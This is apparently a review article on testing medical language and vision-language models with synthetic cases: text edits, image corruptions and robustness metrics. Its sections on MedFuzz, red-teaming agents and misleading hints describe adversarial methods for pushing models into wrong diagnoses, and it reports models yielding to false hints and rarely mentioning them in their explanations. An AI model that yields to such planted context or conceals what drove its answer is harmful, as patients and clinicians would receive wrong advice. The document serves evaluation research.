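# Synthetic data for testing robustness of biomedical language and vision-language models

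## Why are medical AI models tested on synthetic cases?

A medical language model reads and writes text for tasks such as answering medical questions, writing clinical notes and giving advice. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text and answers in text. Developers train both on large collections of past data, and a model that does well on that kind of data can still fail on a patient, scanner or phrasing that the data did not contain. Researchers try to find such failures before they affect patients, often by using synthetic cases, which are test or training cases that someone altered, generated or simulated rather than collected as they occurred.

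Most studies of large language models in clinical medicine do not use data from real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. These counts include every kind of clinical evaluation, not only attempts to make models fail.

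### Two example tasks

A patient might ask a chatbot, "My ankles have been swelling since I started a new blood pressure tablet. Should I stop taking it?" A good answer names the likely side effect, asks about breathlessness, and tells the patient to speak to the prescriber before stopping. Many people now ask chatbots questions like this. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason and a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms.

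Physicians also ask questions, and theirs include more detail. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient. Its simplified example is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and instructions on when to come back. Prescribing opioids or sending the patient to the emergency department would be an error, and so would leaving out the antibiotic.

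A typical task for a VLM is to describe a chest X-ray. The model receives the image with an instruction such as "describe the findings" and writes a short report like "heart size normal, fluid at the base of the left lung, no collapsed lung." Companies are building products for this job. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that Aidoc is developing a feature to draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. A change to either the image or the accompanying text can make the report wrong.

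### Robustness and distribution shift

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs differ from those it was built or tested on. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) define it as the consistency of a model's predictions under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. They found no robustness tests for nearly a third of the 50-odd biomedical models they examined.

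*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts the meanings of "robustness" in 274 records into eight concepts. Some concern how developers build a model, such as robustness to wrong labels in the training data. Others concern accidental changes to a finished model's inputs, its move to a new population or care setting, and deliberate attacks on it.

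Natural shifts in the data come from ordinary changes at a hospital, such as buying a scanner from another manufacturer, lowering the radiation dose, or starting to serve an older population. Researchers usually measure their effect by running the model on external data, meaning real data from hospitals or populations that supplied none of the training data. An adversarial change is one that someone searches for because it makes the model fail. In clinical notes, this may mean swapping one medical term for another or deleting adverbs. In images, it may mean altering pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice.

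Searches for adversarial cases normally stay within a set distance of the original, counted in character edits for text or pixel differences for images. Xian and colleagues rightly object that closeness to the original does not make a case realistic, since a note can differ by three characters and still be one no clinician would write. They also point out that natural and adversarial changes are becoming harder to distinguish. Careless cropping of an image may alter a model's answer as much as a deliberate attack would.

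Adversarial cases can also be real. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected real images of rare anatomy because they expected VLMs to rely on what is typical instead of what the image shows. The 25 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse on these images than on images of typical anatomy.

Testers also have to decide which result to report. If they test a model on one chest X-ray under twenty kinds of blur and noise, the average-case result is the mean score over the twenty versions, and the worst-case result is the lowest score. The same choice arises with groups of patients. A hospital can use average performance to estimate how many errors to expect over a year, provided the test resembles its own mix of cases. Worst-case performance measures how poorly the model does for the patients it serves least well, which a high average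 can hide.

### Four kinds of synthetic case

The simplest synthetic case is a perturbed one, made by changing an existing text or image in a controlled way. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied corruptions, which are changes that lower image quality, to medical images. Some were general, such as motion blur, and others were particular to each type of scan, which for X-rays meant scatter, uneven exposure and grid patterns. For text, Wu and colleagues had a language model propose 20 changes to each consultation, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists picked the 10 that would alter the presentation without altering the right advice. Changes that leave the correct answer unchanged are called label-preserving. They let the tester reuse the old answer key, which is why the method takes so little work.

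In generative editing, an image-generating model repaints part of a real image, for example to add or remove fluid in a lung. The correct answer should then change, so a VLM that gives the same report before and after the edit has made a mistake, provided that the edit worked and changed nothing else in the image.

Other synthetic cases are not based on any single patient. A generator produces a whole image or clinical note, commonly from a written instruction. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 59 studies that generated data such as discharge summaries, radiology reports and colonoscopy images, mainly because real data were scarce or private. The review classes the purpose of each dataset as training, supplementing real data or protecting privacy. It has no class for testing, although it mentions that a few of the public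 datasets serve as benchmarks. A generated image that is good enough to add to a training set may not be good enough to judge whether a model's answer is wrong. If the image was generated from the instruction "pneumonia in the right lower lobe", that instruction is also its label, and an expert has to check whether the image shows pneumonia.

The last kind is the simulated patient, a language model instructed to play a patient in conversation with the system under test. It replies to whatever the system asks, and only a live exchange like this can show that a chatbot never asked about breathlessness, for example. A generated transcript differs because it is finished before any test begins. NoteChat, one of the systems in the review by Rao and colleagues, produces such transcripts by writing both sides of a conversation between a doctor and a patient.

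A real failure case is an unaltered case from practice that a model gets wrong. Nobody can dismiss it as unrealistic, but it is often hard to interpret because so much differs at once. If a model misreads an X-ray from another hospital, the scanner, the patient's age and the disease may all be unfamiliar, and the tester cannot tell which of them caused the error. Testers can avoid this problem by using a perturbation, which changes one thing about a case and keeps the rest the same.

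The line between real and synthetic cases is not always clear. Mayer and colleagues resized their images and removed markings that gave away the answer. Wu and colleagues started with real consultations, but physicians changed ages, laboratory values and other incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients. Strictly speaking, every case in that test is therefore synthetic, though each keeps a question that a physician really asked.

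### Why real failures are hard to collect

Horseshoe kidney is a condition in which the two kidneys join, usually at their lower ends, into one U-shaped organ. It affects about 1 person in 500, a figure that appears both in Mayer and colleagues' work and in a urological review, *Nephron-Sparing Strategies for Tumor-Bearing Horseshoe Kidney*. To expect 100 examples, a researcher therefore needs the scans of

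100 × 500 = 50,000 patients.

The case report *Horseshoe kidney with triple renal arteries and an aberrant right testicular artery* gives a range from 1 in 600 to 1 in 400 for horseshoe kidney, so finding 100 examples would take between 40,000 and 60,000 patients. At a rate of 1 in 500, 50,000 patients yield 100 examples on average, but a researcher who wants a 95% chance of finding at least 100 has to plan for an expected 117, or about 58,500 patients.

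These patients must all have had a scan that shows the kidneys, and the model may fail on only some of the scans that show the condition. If it gets half of the horseshoe kidneys right, finding 100 failures requires 100,000 patients. Mayer and colleagues put the rate of situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, at about 1 person in 10,000, so finding even 100 examples requires a million patients.

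Smaller collections are possible, but they measure performance less precisely. With 100 cases and a model that is right about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way; with 25 cases it is about 20. At least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had sample sizes below 30. Mayer and colleagues searched public repositories for images of rare anatomy across many body regions and ended up with 100, spread over 34 questions. They had four atypical images for the question of which side the heart's tip points to, so a model could only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% on that question. The images also came with little information about the patients' other conditions, and because they were public, some models may have been trained on them.

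Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing samples of a model's answers, one alternative to testing on synthetic cases, cannot reliably catch the rare, severe failures that matter most for safety. The arithmetic supports them. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 1,000 replies, a physician who reads 300 replies at random has about a 74% chance of never seeing one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires reading roughly 3,000 replies, and the developer may have released a new model by the time that review is finished.

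Privacy and labelling also make real cases hard to use for testing. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 consultations at Stanford. Three physicians sampled from these, found 149 with enough detail and clinical importance, and rewrote them to protect the patients. Specialists approved enough of them for a final set of 100, but in 61% of the cases they had to add missing details or make small changes to the recommendations. A panel of 29 physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, with three raters for each, making 12,747 judgements in total. Labelled data is also scarce in imaging. Peng (2025) notes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that few image collections are diverse and high-quality, and even fewer have expert labels that others can reuse to train or test a model.

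Checking 20 suggestions per consultation gave Wu and colleagues another 1,000 cases with label-preserving changes. This saved an enormous amount of work, but the extra cases are ten further versions of each of the same 100 clinical problems. They show whether a model's advice is stable and add little about problems outside the original hundred. Synthetic cases are easiest to make where real ones are already plentiful. Blurring an image of two ordinary kidneys, for example, cannot turn them into a horseshoe kidney. An image generator might produce one, but Mayer and colleagues warn that the shortage of real examples may also make realistic synthetic ones hard to produce.

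### How researchers measure robustness

Most measures of robustness compare a model's score on unaltered cases with its score on altered ones. The score may be accuracy or, for a classifier, AUROC or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MCC runs from -1 to 1 and stays informative when one class is rare.

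The absolute drop is the clean score minus the altered score. When there are many perturbations, Cui and colleagues take the drop for each one and average the results. The relative drop divides the absolute drop by the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − altered score) ÷ clean score.

In a 2026 test, Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model that now has newer versions, answered 67.0% of questions about clean medical images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 36.1 points to 30.9% when the images were perturbed, a relative drop of 54%. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered only 50.0% correctly on clean images, but its relative drop was 12%, which left it clearly ahead of Gemini on perturbed images at about 44%.

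Neither drop accounts for guessing. If every question had four options, a model that ignored the image would still get about 25% right, and a fall from 67% to 31% would remove most of the accuracy gained from the image. A small drop can also mislead, because a model that started near chance cannot fall much further. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without the clean score.

The worst-group score is a model's lowest score on any group of cases, whether the tester groups them by scanner, hospital, age or something else. Suppose 90% of a hospital's X-rays come from one scanner, on which a model is 92% accurate, and 10% come from another, on which it is 60% accurate. The average accuracy seems fine at 88.8%, but the worst-group score is 60%. This measure needs enough cases in every group, because with many small groups, one will probably score very low by chance.

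The share of answers that change is how often the model's answer after an alteration differs from its answer before. It can be high even when accuracy stays the same. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the absolute drop is zero, but a fifth of the answers have changed. A lower share is better for label-preserving changes, but when an edit adds or removes a disease, an unchanged answer is a failure. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a careful tester repeats the unaltered question to see how much of the change is noise.

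### What the evidence has to show

A drop in a model's performance on synthetic cases applies only to the cases tested. Whether the model would also do worse with real patients depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does a synthetic test find real weaknesses? A model may fail on a kind of noise that no scanner produces, or pass every test of blur and then fail on a horseshoe kidney.
2. Does it measure their size? A test can pick out a genuine weakness and still get the number badly wrong. A loss of 36 points on artificially damaged images does not mean a loss of 36 points in a clinic, where most images may be clean.
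3. Does training on synthetic cases reduce the weaknesses? A model can learn to cope with artificial blur and be no better with the images from a different hospital.

A yes to the first question does not answer the others. A hospital that wants a list of things to watch for needs only the first answered, while one deciding whether a model is safe enough to use also needs the second. Answering the other questions requires external data and real failure cases, and the shortage of these makes synthetic cases attractive but also hard to check. Some of the best evidence comes from image classifiers that take no text. It applies only partly to VLMs, which can also misinterpret the question or word the answer badly.

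## How is clinical text altered to expose errors?

Testers usually take a question with a known answer, change the wording, and ask the model again. They can apply the same fixed edits to every question, such as adding typos, or have a program rewrite each question until the model gets it wrong. Both methods produce a failure rate, but only the rate from fixed edits can indicate how often a model would fail in use, and only if the edits resemble what people really write.

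### Fixed edits

This invented vignette has a simple answer:

> A 58-year-old woman has had swollen ankles for two weeks. She started amlodipine 10 mg daily a month ago. She reports no breathlessness. What is the most likely cause?

Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, commonly causes ankle swelling, so the likely cause is the tablet. Here are eight ways to edit the vignette.

| Edit | Altered text | Correct answer |
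|---|---|---|
| Typo | She started amlodpine 10 mg daily | Same |
| Deletion | She started 10 mg daily a month ago | No longer clear |
| Abbreviation | 58F, ankle swelling 2 wks, started amlodipine 10 mg daily 1 mo ago, no SOB | Same |
| Paraphrase | Over the past two weeks, a 58-year-old woman's ankles have swollen | Same |
| Brand name | She started Norvasc 10 mg daily | Same |
| Different drug | She started amiloride 10 mg daily | Changes |
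| Negation removed | She reports breathlessness | Heart failure becomes a serious possibility |
| Irrelevant detail | Her sister is recovering from a hip replacement | Same |

Norvasc is a brand name for amlodipine. Amiloride has a similar name but is a diuretic, which makes the body lose fluid, so it is unlikely to cause swelling. Five of the edits are label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same, but a reliable model should change its answer when an edit changes the drug or removes the word "no". Deleting the drug's name makes scoring awkward, because a model that still answers "amlodipine" is guessing, but a tester who reuses the old answer key will mark it right.

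Software can make these edits in bulk, with mixed results. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a method that finds medical terms in a question, looks up synonyms, and picks the one with the highest similarity score. A high score does not guarantee the same meaning. The method correctly changes "fever" to "pyrexia", but it also changes "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, to "stethoscope", the instrument. The models Alkaeed tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. They mostly tolerated single-word swaps and had more trouble with reordered sentences and misleading context.

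Abbreviations matter because they are common in clinical notes but absent from exam questions. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues cite a repository of notes in which 19% of words were abbreviations. They abbreviated and restyled questions from MedQA, a widely used set based on the US medical licensing exam, while keeping the clinical information. They tested nine models, including gpt-oss-120b and MedGemma, and describe them as fragile at every size when asked to give a diagnosis in their own words.

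Extra text can also cause errors, even when it contains nothing new. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserts repeated evidence, paraphrased evidence or irrelevant text into a case and counts how often the final diagnosis changes. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier software, but irrelevant details in a patient's story can still mislead them.

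In some tests, the model's output should change to match the edit. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) replaces up to 1, 4 or 16 terms in the conclusion of a radiology report, for example "substantial" with "small". The model then has to explain the altered report to a patient. If the altered report describes a small finding, the explanation should too. The model fails if it instead writes what such reports usually contain.

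### Typos, homophones and missing words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested the kind of mistakes that tired or ill people make. The study, published in JMIR AI, used a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model trained on biomedical text. It applied three edits at three levels:

- typos in 10, 30 or 50% of characters
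- homophones, such as "decease" for "disease", in 10, 20 or 30% of words
- deletion of 10, 30 or 50% of words.

The models judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease. GPT and Llama also answered questions about clinical notes.

Of 270 results, 38 improved after the edit and 113 fell by less than 5%. Another 104 fell by 5% to 50%, and 15 fell by more than half. Joshi concludes that the models were more robust than expected, since 56% of the results were stable or better.

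The figure of 270 overstates the amount of evidence because it counts each of the 72 combinations of model, task, edit and level three or four times, once for every metric, such as accuracy or precision. With one metric per combination, 40 of the 72 were stable or better, which is still 56%. But only five improved, so the share of improvements falls from 14% to 7%.

All four severe losses among those 72 came from deleted words. Deletion can remove information that the answer depends on, so such a loss may not reflect a weakness in the model. In the larger count, 12 of the 15 severe losses came from the tweet task, which has little to do with clinical care.

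Some of the improvements are also doubtful. One abstract was about gallbladder cancer, which is both a neoplasm (a tumour) and a digestive disease. The answer key listed it as a digestive disease, so the study marked the model wrong when it answered neoplasm. When an edit garbled the words "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease, and its score went up only because the new answer matched a debatable label.

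The typo levels are also harsh. One wrong character in ten is already sloppy typing, and few people could follow a question with half its characters wrong. The stable results at the low level are therefore fairly reassuring for these models, but an average over all three levels does not estimate the effect of typos in practice.

### MedFuzz and adversarial search

An adversarial search uses the tested model's replies to decide what to change next, unlike fixed edits, which don't depend on the model. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unexpected input until it breaks. An attacker language model rewrites MedQA questions, and a target language model answers them.

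1. The target answers the original question, explains its reasoning, and rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5. The search continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The attacker receives the question, the correct answer, and the target's reasoning and confidence ratings. It writes a plan for misleading the target.
3. The attacker rewrites the question. It may add details about the patient's background, but it must not change the correct answer or add medical evidence for a wrong one.
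4. The target answers the new version in a fresh session, with no record of earlier attempts.
5. If the target is still right, the attacker analyses why the attempt failed and tries again. The search ends at the first wrong answer or after five attempts.

Ness and colleagues chose background details because the exam's writers avoid any that might encourage stereotyped reasoning. Descriptions of real patients include such details, and a clinician may well paste them into a chatbot.

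In their main example, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The target, GPT-3.5, correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that the family was poor and trusted herbal remedies, that the parents came from a region where another inherited blood variant, HbC, was more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The target switched to HbC. The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease, so a clinician should keep the original answer. However, the parents' region and the sibling's condition are weak evidence about inherited blood disorders. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that these details make the wrong options more likely, so the attacker did not strictly follow its own rules.

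Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* article charts accuracy after each attempt. All the models shown have since been replaced, so the figures don't describe current ones.

| Target model | Original questions | After 1 rewrite | After 4 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
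| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% |

After the attacks, GPT-4 and Claude both scored more than ten points below the 76.6% human average that the article cites, yet it describes them as still comparable to human test-takers. Its claim that later attempts do less damage is roughly true of Claude, but GPT-4 lost 13.0 points on the first rewrite, 1.8 on the second, 3.5 on the third and 6.9 on the fourth.

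Accuracy in such a search can only go down, because the search stops at the first wrong answer and counts the question as wrong, even if the target would have answered correctly on another try. Ness and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Some of the losses would therefore have happened without any rewriting, and the chart cannot show how many. To find out, a tester would have to ask the original question as many times as the search asks rewritten versions.

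They did address chance in individual cases, with a permutation test. The attacker writes 30 control versions of a successful rewrite, with the same sentence structure and number of words but different background details. In one control for the sickle cell case, the parents are researchers in a region where malaria is more common, and the child is well nourished. The tester estimates the target's chance of answering correctly on the original question, on the attack and on each control. The effect of the attack is

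d = |chance correct after attack − chance correct on original|,

and the p-value is the share of controls whose own effect is at least as large as d. A small p-value means that the content of the attack mattered, since adding a similar amount of other text rarely did the same.

Physicians on the team picked four successful attacks on GPT-3.5 for this test. Only the sickle cell attack had a larger effect than all 30 controls, which gives a p-value below 1/30, or about 0.03. The next lowest p-value was 0.1. A standard correction for running four tests multiplies each p-value by four, which raises the bound for the sickle cell attack to about 0.13. The test is a good idea, but these results do not establish that the attacks worked because of stereotypes.

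### Red-teaming agents

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, automated it with an agent that chooses among six editing tools and can combine them over up to five rounds. They tested 16 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions that each model had first answered correctly. After the edits, the median model failed on 94% of them, and the most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

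These rates are much higher than MedFuzz's, partly because the task is different. Two of the tools add distractions, either an irrelevant story or a sentence that favours a wrong answer, and a third adds more wrong options. The other three change the correct answer on purpose:

- One replaces the correct option with a statement such as "None of the options are correct".
- Another inserts an impossible measurement, such as a temperature of 48°C, and the model has to notice it.
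- The last inverts the question, so that the model must list every treatment that is *not* the best one, and a partial list counts as wrong.

Inversion was the most effective tool, with an average failure rate of 60%. A model that misreads an inverted question has made a real mistake, but on a new and harder question. The 94% is therefore not the share of correct answers that become wrong when someone rephrases a question or adds a harmless detail.

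Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 96% of the inverted ones valid, 97% of those with impossible values, and 86% of those with extra options. The 14% error rate for extra options would be tolerable in a fixed test, but it matters more in a search, because the agent stops as soon as the model's answer differs from the key. If a question is faulty and the model gives a defensible answer that differs from the key, the search still records a model failure. Faulty questions are therefore likely to be more common among the recorded failures than among all the altered questions.

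Pan and colleagues also tested models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The agent rewrote each case only once, targeting a criterion that the model's first reply had met. The six best models then failed that criterion in 76% of cases on average. This is stronger evidence than the exam result because the requests were realistic and the agent had no repeated attempts. The agent still chose which criterion to target, so the rate does not measure how often ordinary rewording would cause a failure.

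A further test altered who the patient was or how the patient wrote, such as by using limited English, slang or an angry tone. Edits to identity, language and emotion each changed about 24% of answers, while a single sentence appealing to authority, habit or a recent case changed 81%. Pan and colleagues asked each question five times and took the majority answer, which removes much of the random variation. Again, though, the agent picked the edit that seemed most likely to work on each question.

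### Misleading hints

Other testers skip the search and add the same kinds of misleading hint to every question. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adds "I think the correct answer is x" for each wrong option, with or without a claim to be a medical expert. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) uses a language model to keep only questions where a single type of misinformation would fit all the wrong options naturally. The model then writes a misleading sentence for each wrong option and, for comparison, a truthful one for the right option.

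In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues wrote 14 hinted versions of each of 1,804 questions, using seven types of hint to point to each of two options. They counted a model as giving in when it chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high resisted the hints about ten percentage points more often than the open models. Hints that cited clinical guidelines caused the least disruption, which is a little surprising because clinicians would be expected to follow guidelines.

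The reported effects of misleading hints vary widely. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed wrong hints in 80%, 74% and 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint when they explained their answers. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025), seven established types of biased hint lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.4% on average, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1%. The wording of the hints probably explains much of the difference. Another possible reason, suggested by Pan and colleagues, is that models have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam questions.

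Manczak and colleagues got very different results when they challenged models after they had answered. They asked 1,273 MedQA questions and followed each answer with a single message. The most damaging message was a passage of four to ten sentences in favour of another option, presented as the result of a medical database search. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5%, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-4.1's fell from 92.5% to 47.8%. In a later version of the work, they report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 25.5%.

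Claude's drop in accuracy may come partly from being questioned at all. Manczak and colleagues included neutral follow-ups as a control and conclude that these did little harm. That was true of most models, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 69.6% after a neutral request to check its assumptions. The misleading passage clearly lowered it further.

Newer models seem to resist blunt pressure better. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under five levels of pressure to accept false claims about a patient's record. At the highest level, the message said a doctor named in the record had confirmed the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave in only occasionally. The test used only ten records, too few to distinguish a model that gives in 1% of the time from one that gives in 5% of the time. It also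 used direct demands, which Manczak and colleagues found did less harm than plausible background text.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Suppose that every rewrite of a question has a 2% chance of making a model fail, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A tester who stops at the first failure will report that the attack succeeds on about 33% of questions. With 100 attempts, the figure rises to 87%, even though the model is no worse and a user who sends one message still faces a 2% risk.

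This calculation cannot be reversed to get the risk per message from a search's success rate, because attempts on the same question are rarely independent. Suppose the model always fails on one question in 50, however it is worded, and never fails on the rest. The average risk is again 2%, but 20 attempts per question now find failures in only 2% of questions. An attacker that learns from each reply raises the success rate. The same 2% risk can therefore produce almost any success rate, depending on the questions, the attacker and the number of attempts.

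In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios, with edits such as removed context, conflicting details and changed demographics. The scenarios covered nine areas, including medical errors, privacy and bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. The researchers, who work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, argue that worst cases and variability are a better guide to safety than averages.

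A high average can hide a dangerous answer, but the lowest of 690 scores may depend on a single reply. Ranked by minimum score, GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.53) ties with GPT-5 and beats Claude Opus 4.1, but few people would choose a model on that basis. If Claude scored 0 exactly once, it failed completely in about 0.14% of replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8%. The minimum also tends to fall as testers add scenarios. The scores themselves are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the first judge of every reply. Human reviewers checked 10% of the replies and found that the automated judge had given too high a score to some that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step.

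A search is still a good way to find problems. One valid case in which a model recommends a dangerous dose is enough to show that it can happen, and developers can keep the case to test later versions. To estimate how often it happens, a tester instead samples messages as people write them, sends each one to the model once, and counts both right and wrong answers.

Where such a sample is not available, a rough estimate needs two numbers: how often an edit occurs in practice, and how often it causes an error. Joshi cites a figure of about 14% for the share of health searches that contain typos. If a typo caused an extra error 2% of the time, then among 10,000 questions 1,400 would contain typos and

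1,400 × 0.02 = 28

would get a wrong answer because of them. The 2% is invented for the example. The 14% comes from a paper published in 2004, long before people typed their symptoms into chatbots, so even this simple estimate needs newer data.

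## How are medical images degraded to imitate real defects?

Testers can apply fixed edits to images as well as to text, for example by adding blur or noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich popularized the method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs. Medical versions include MedMNIST-C, for image classifiers, and a set of artefacts that Cheng and colleagues tried on VLMs. MedFM-Robust, which Cui and colleagues released in May 2026, has 40 perturbations for eight types of image. Twelve suit any image, and the other 28 imitate defects of a particular type of scan.

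### What each corruption imitates

The general corruptions alter pixels with simple arithmetic. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and motion blur averages along one direction. JPEG compression and pixelation discard fine detail. The other five change the brightness or contrast, or rotate, scale or shift the image.

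| Image type | Simulated defect | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Gaussian noise | Heat in the detector's electronics |
| Any | Motion blur | The patient or camera moves during the exposure |
| Any | Brightness or contrast change | Poor exposure or display settings |
| Any | Rotation or shift | The patient lies at a different angle or position |
| CT | Metal streaks | An implant blocks most of the X-rays along some paths |
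| CT | Cupping (a falsely dark centre) | The body absorbs low-energy X-rays first, so the remaining beam passes through more easily |
| MRI | Ghosting (faint repeated outlines) | The patient breathes or the heart beats while the scanner collects its signal |
| MRI | Uneven brightness, called a bias field | The scanner's radio field is stronger in some places than in others |
| Ultrasound | Shadowing | Bone, gas or a stone stops the sound, leaving a dark band behind it |
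| Pathology slide | Stain variation | Laboratories use different dyes, staining times and slide scanners |
| Endoscopy | Bright spots and bubbles | Wet tissue reflects the lamp, and fluid froths |
| X-ray | Scatter | The body deflects some X-rays, which then hit the wrong part of the detector |

Pixelation has no cause inside a scanner. It usually comes from software that shrinks an image or hides someone's identity.

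Many real defects arise before the image is made. A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the image from those measurements, so an error in one measurement spreads along a line across the image. Noise added to the finished image does not spread this way. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning et al., 2026), which tests 40 VLMs on 18 kinds of degradation, therefore adds low-dose CT noise to the measurements. To imitate a faster MRI scan, it discards some of the frequency measurements from which the scanner builds its image. This is closer to the physics but still approximate, because *MedQ-Deg* starts from finished images and has to work back to the measurements.

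### Setting the severity with SSIM

A blur has a radius and noise has a strength, and there is no obvious way to tell which radius matches which strength. Cui and colleagues put every perturbation on one scale using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares an altered image with the original. Software divides both images into small patches and computes, for each pair of patches,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)].

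Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. The SSIM of the whole image is the average over all patches, and two identical images score 1.

MedFM-Robust has five severity levels:

| Level | SSIM |
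|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90–0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80–0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.79 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50–0.59 |

A binary search finds the setting for each level. Suppose the target is level 3, an SSIM from 0.70 to 0.79, and the blur radius can range from 0 to 16 pixels. The program first tries 8. If the SSIM is below 0.70, the blur is too strong, so it tries 4. If the SSIM is then above 0.79, it tries 6. It keeps halving the range until the SSIM falls within the band or it reaches its limit on attempts. Some perturbations never reach level 5, so an average at that level may cover fewer of them than an average at level 1.

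The mean drop at level *s* is then

mean drop = (1/n) × Σ (clean score − score under perturbation *p* at level *s*),

where the sum runs over the *n* perturbations in a category, either general or scan-specific.

### Equal SSIM does not mean equal damage

The levels are comparable only if two images with the same SSIM have lost about the same amount of diagnostic information, which SSIM does not guarantee.

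Take a patch with an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and add 100 to every pixel. The contrast and the pattern stay the same, so the second factor in the formula cancels out. Ignoring the small constants, that leaves

SSIM = (2 × 100 × 200) ÷ (100² + 200²) = 0.80.

This is level 2, but the image has lost no information as long as no pixel exceeds 255, because subtracting the 100 restores the original. Suppose instead that an edit erases a hairline fracture that occupies 1% of the patches. If SSIM falls to 0 in those patches and stays at 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.99, which is too mild a change even for level 1, although the edit removed the only finding that mattered.

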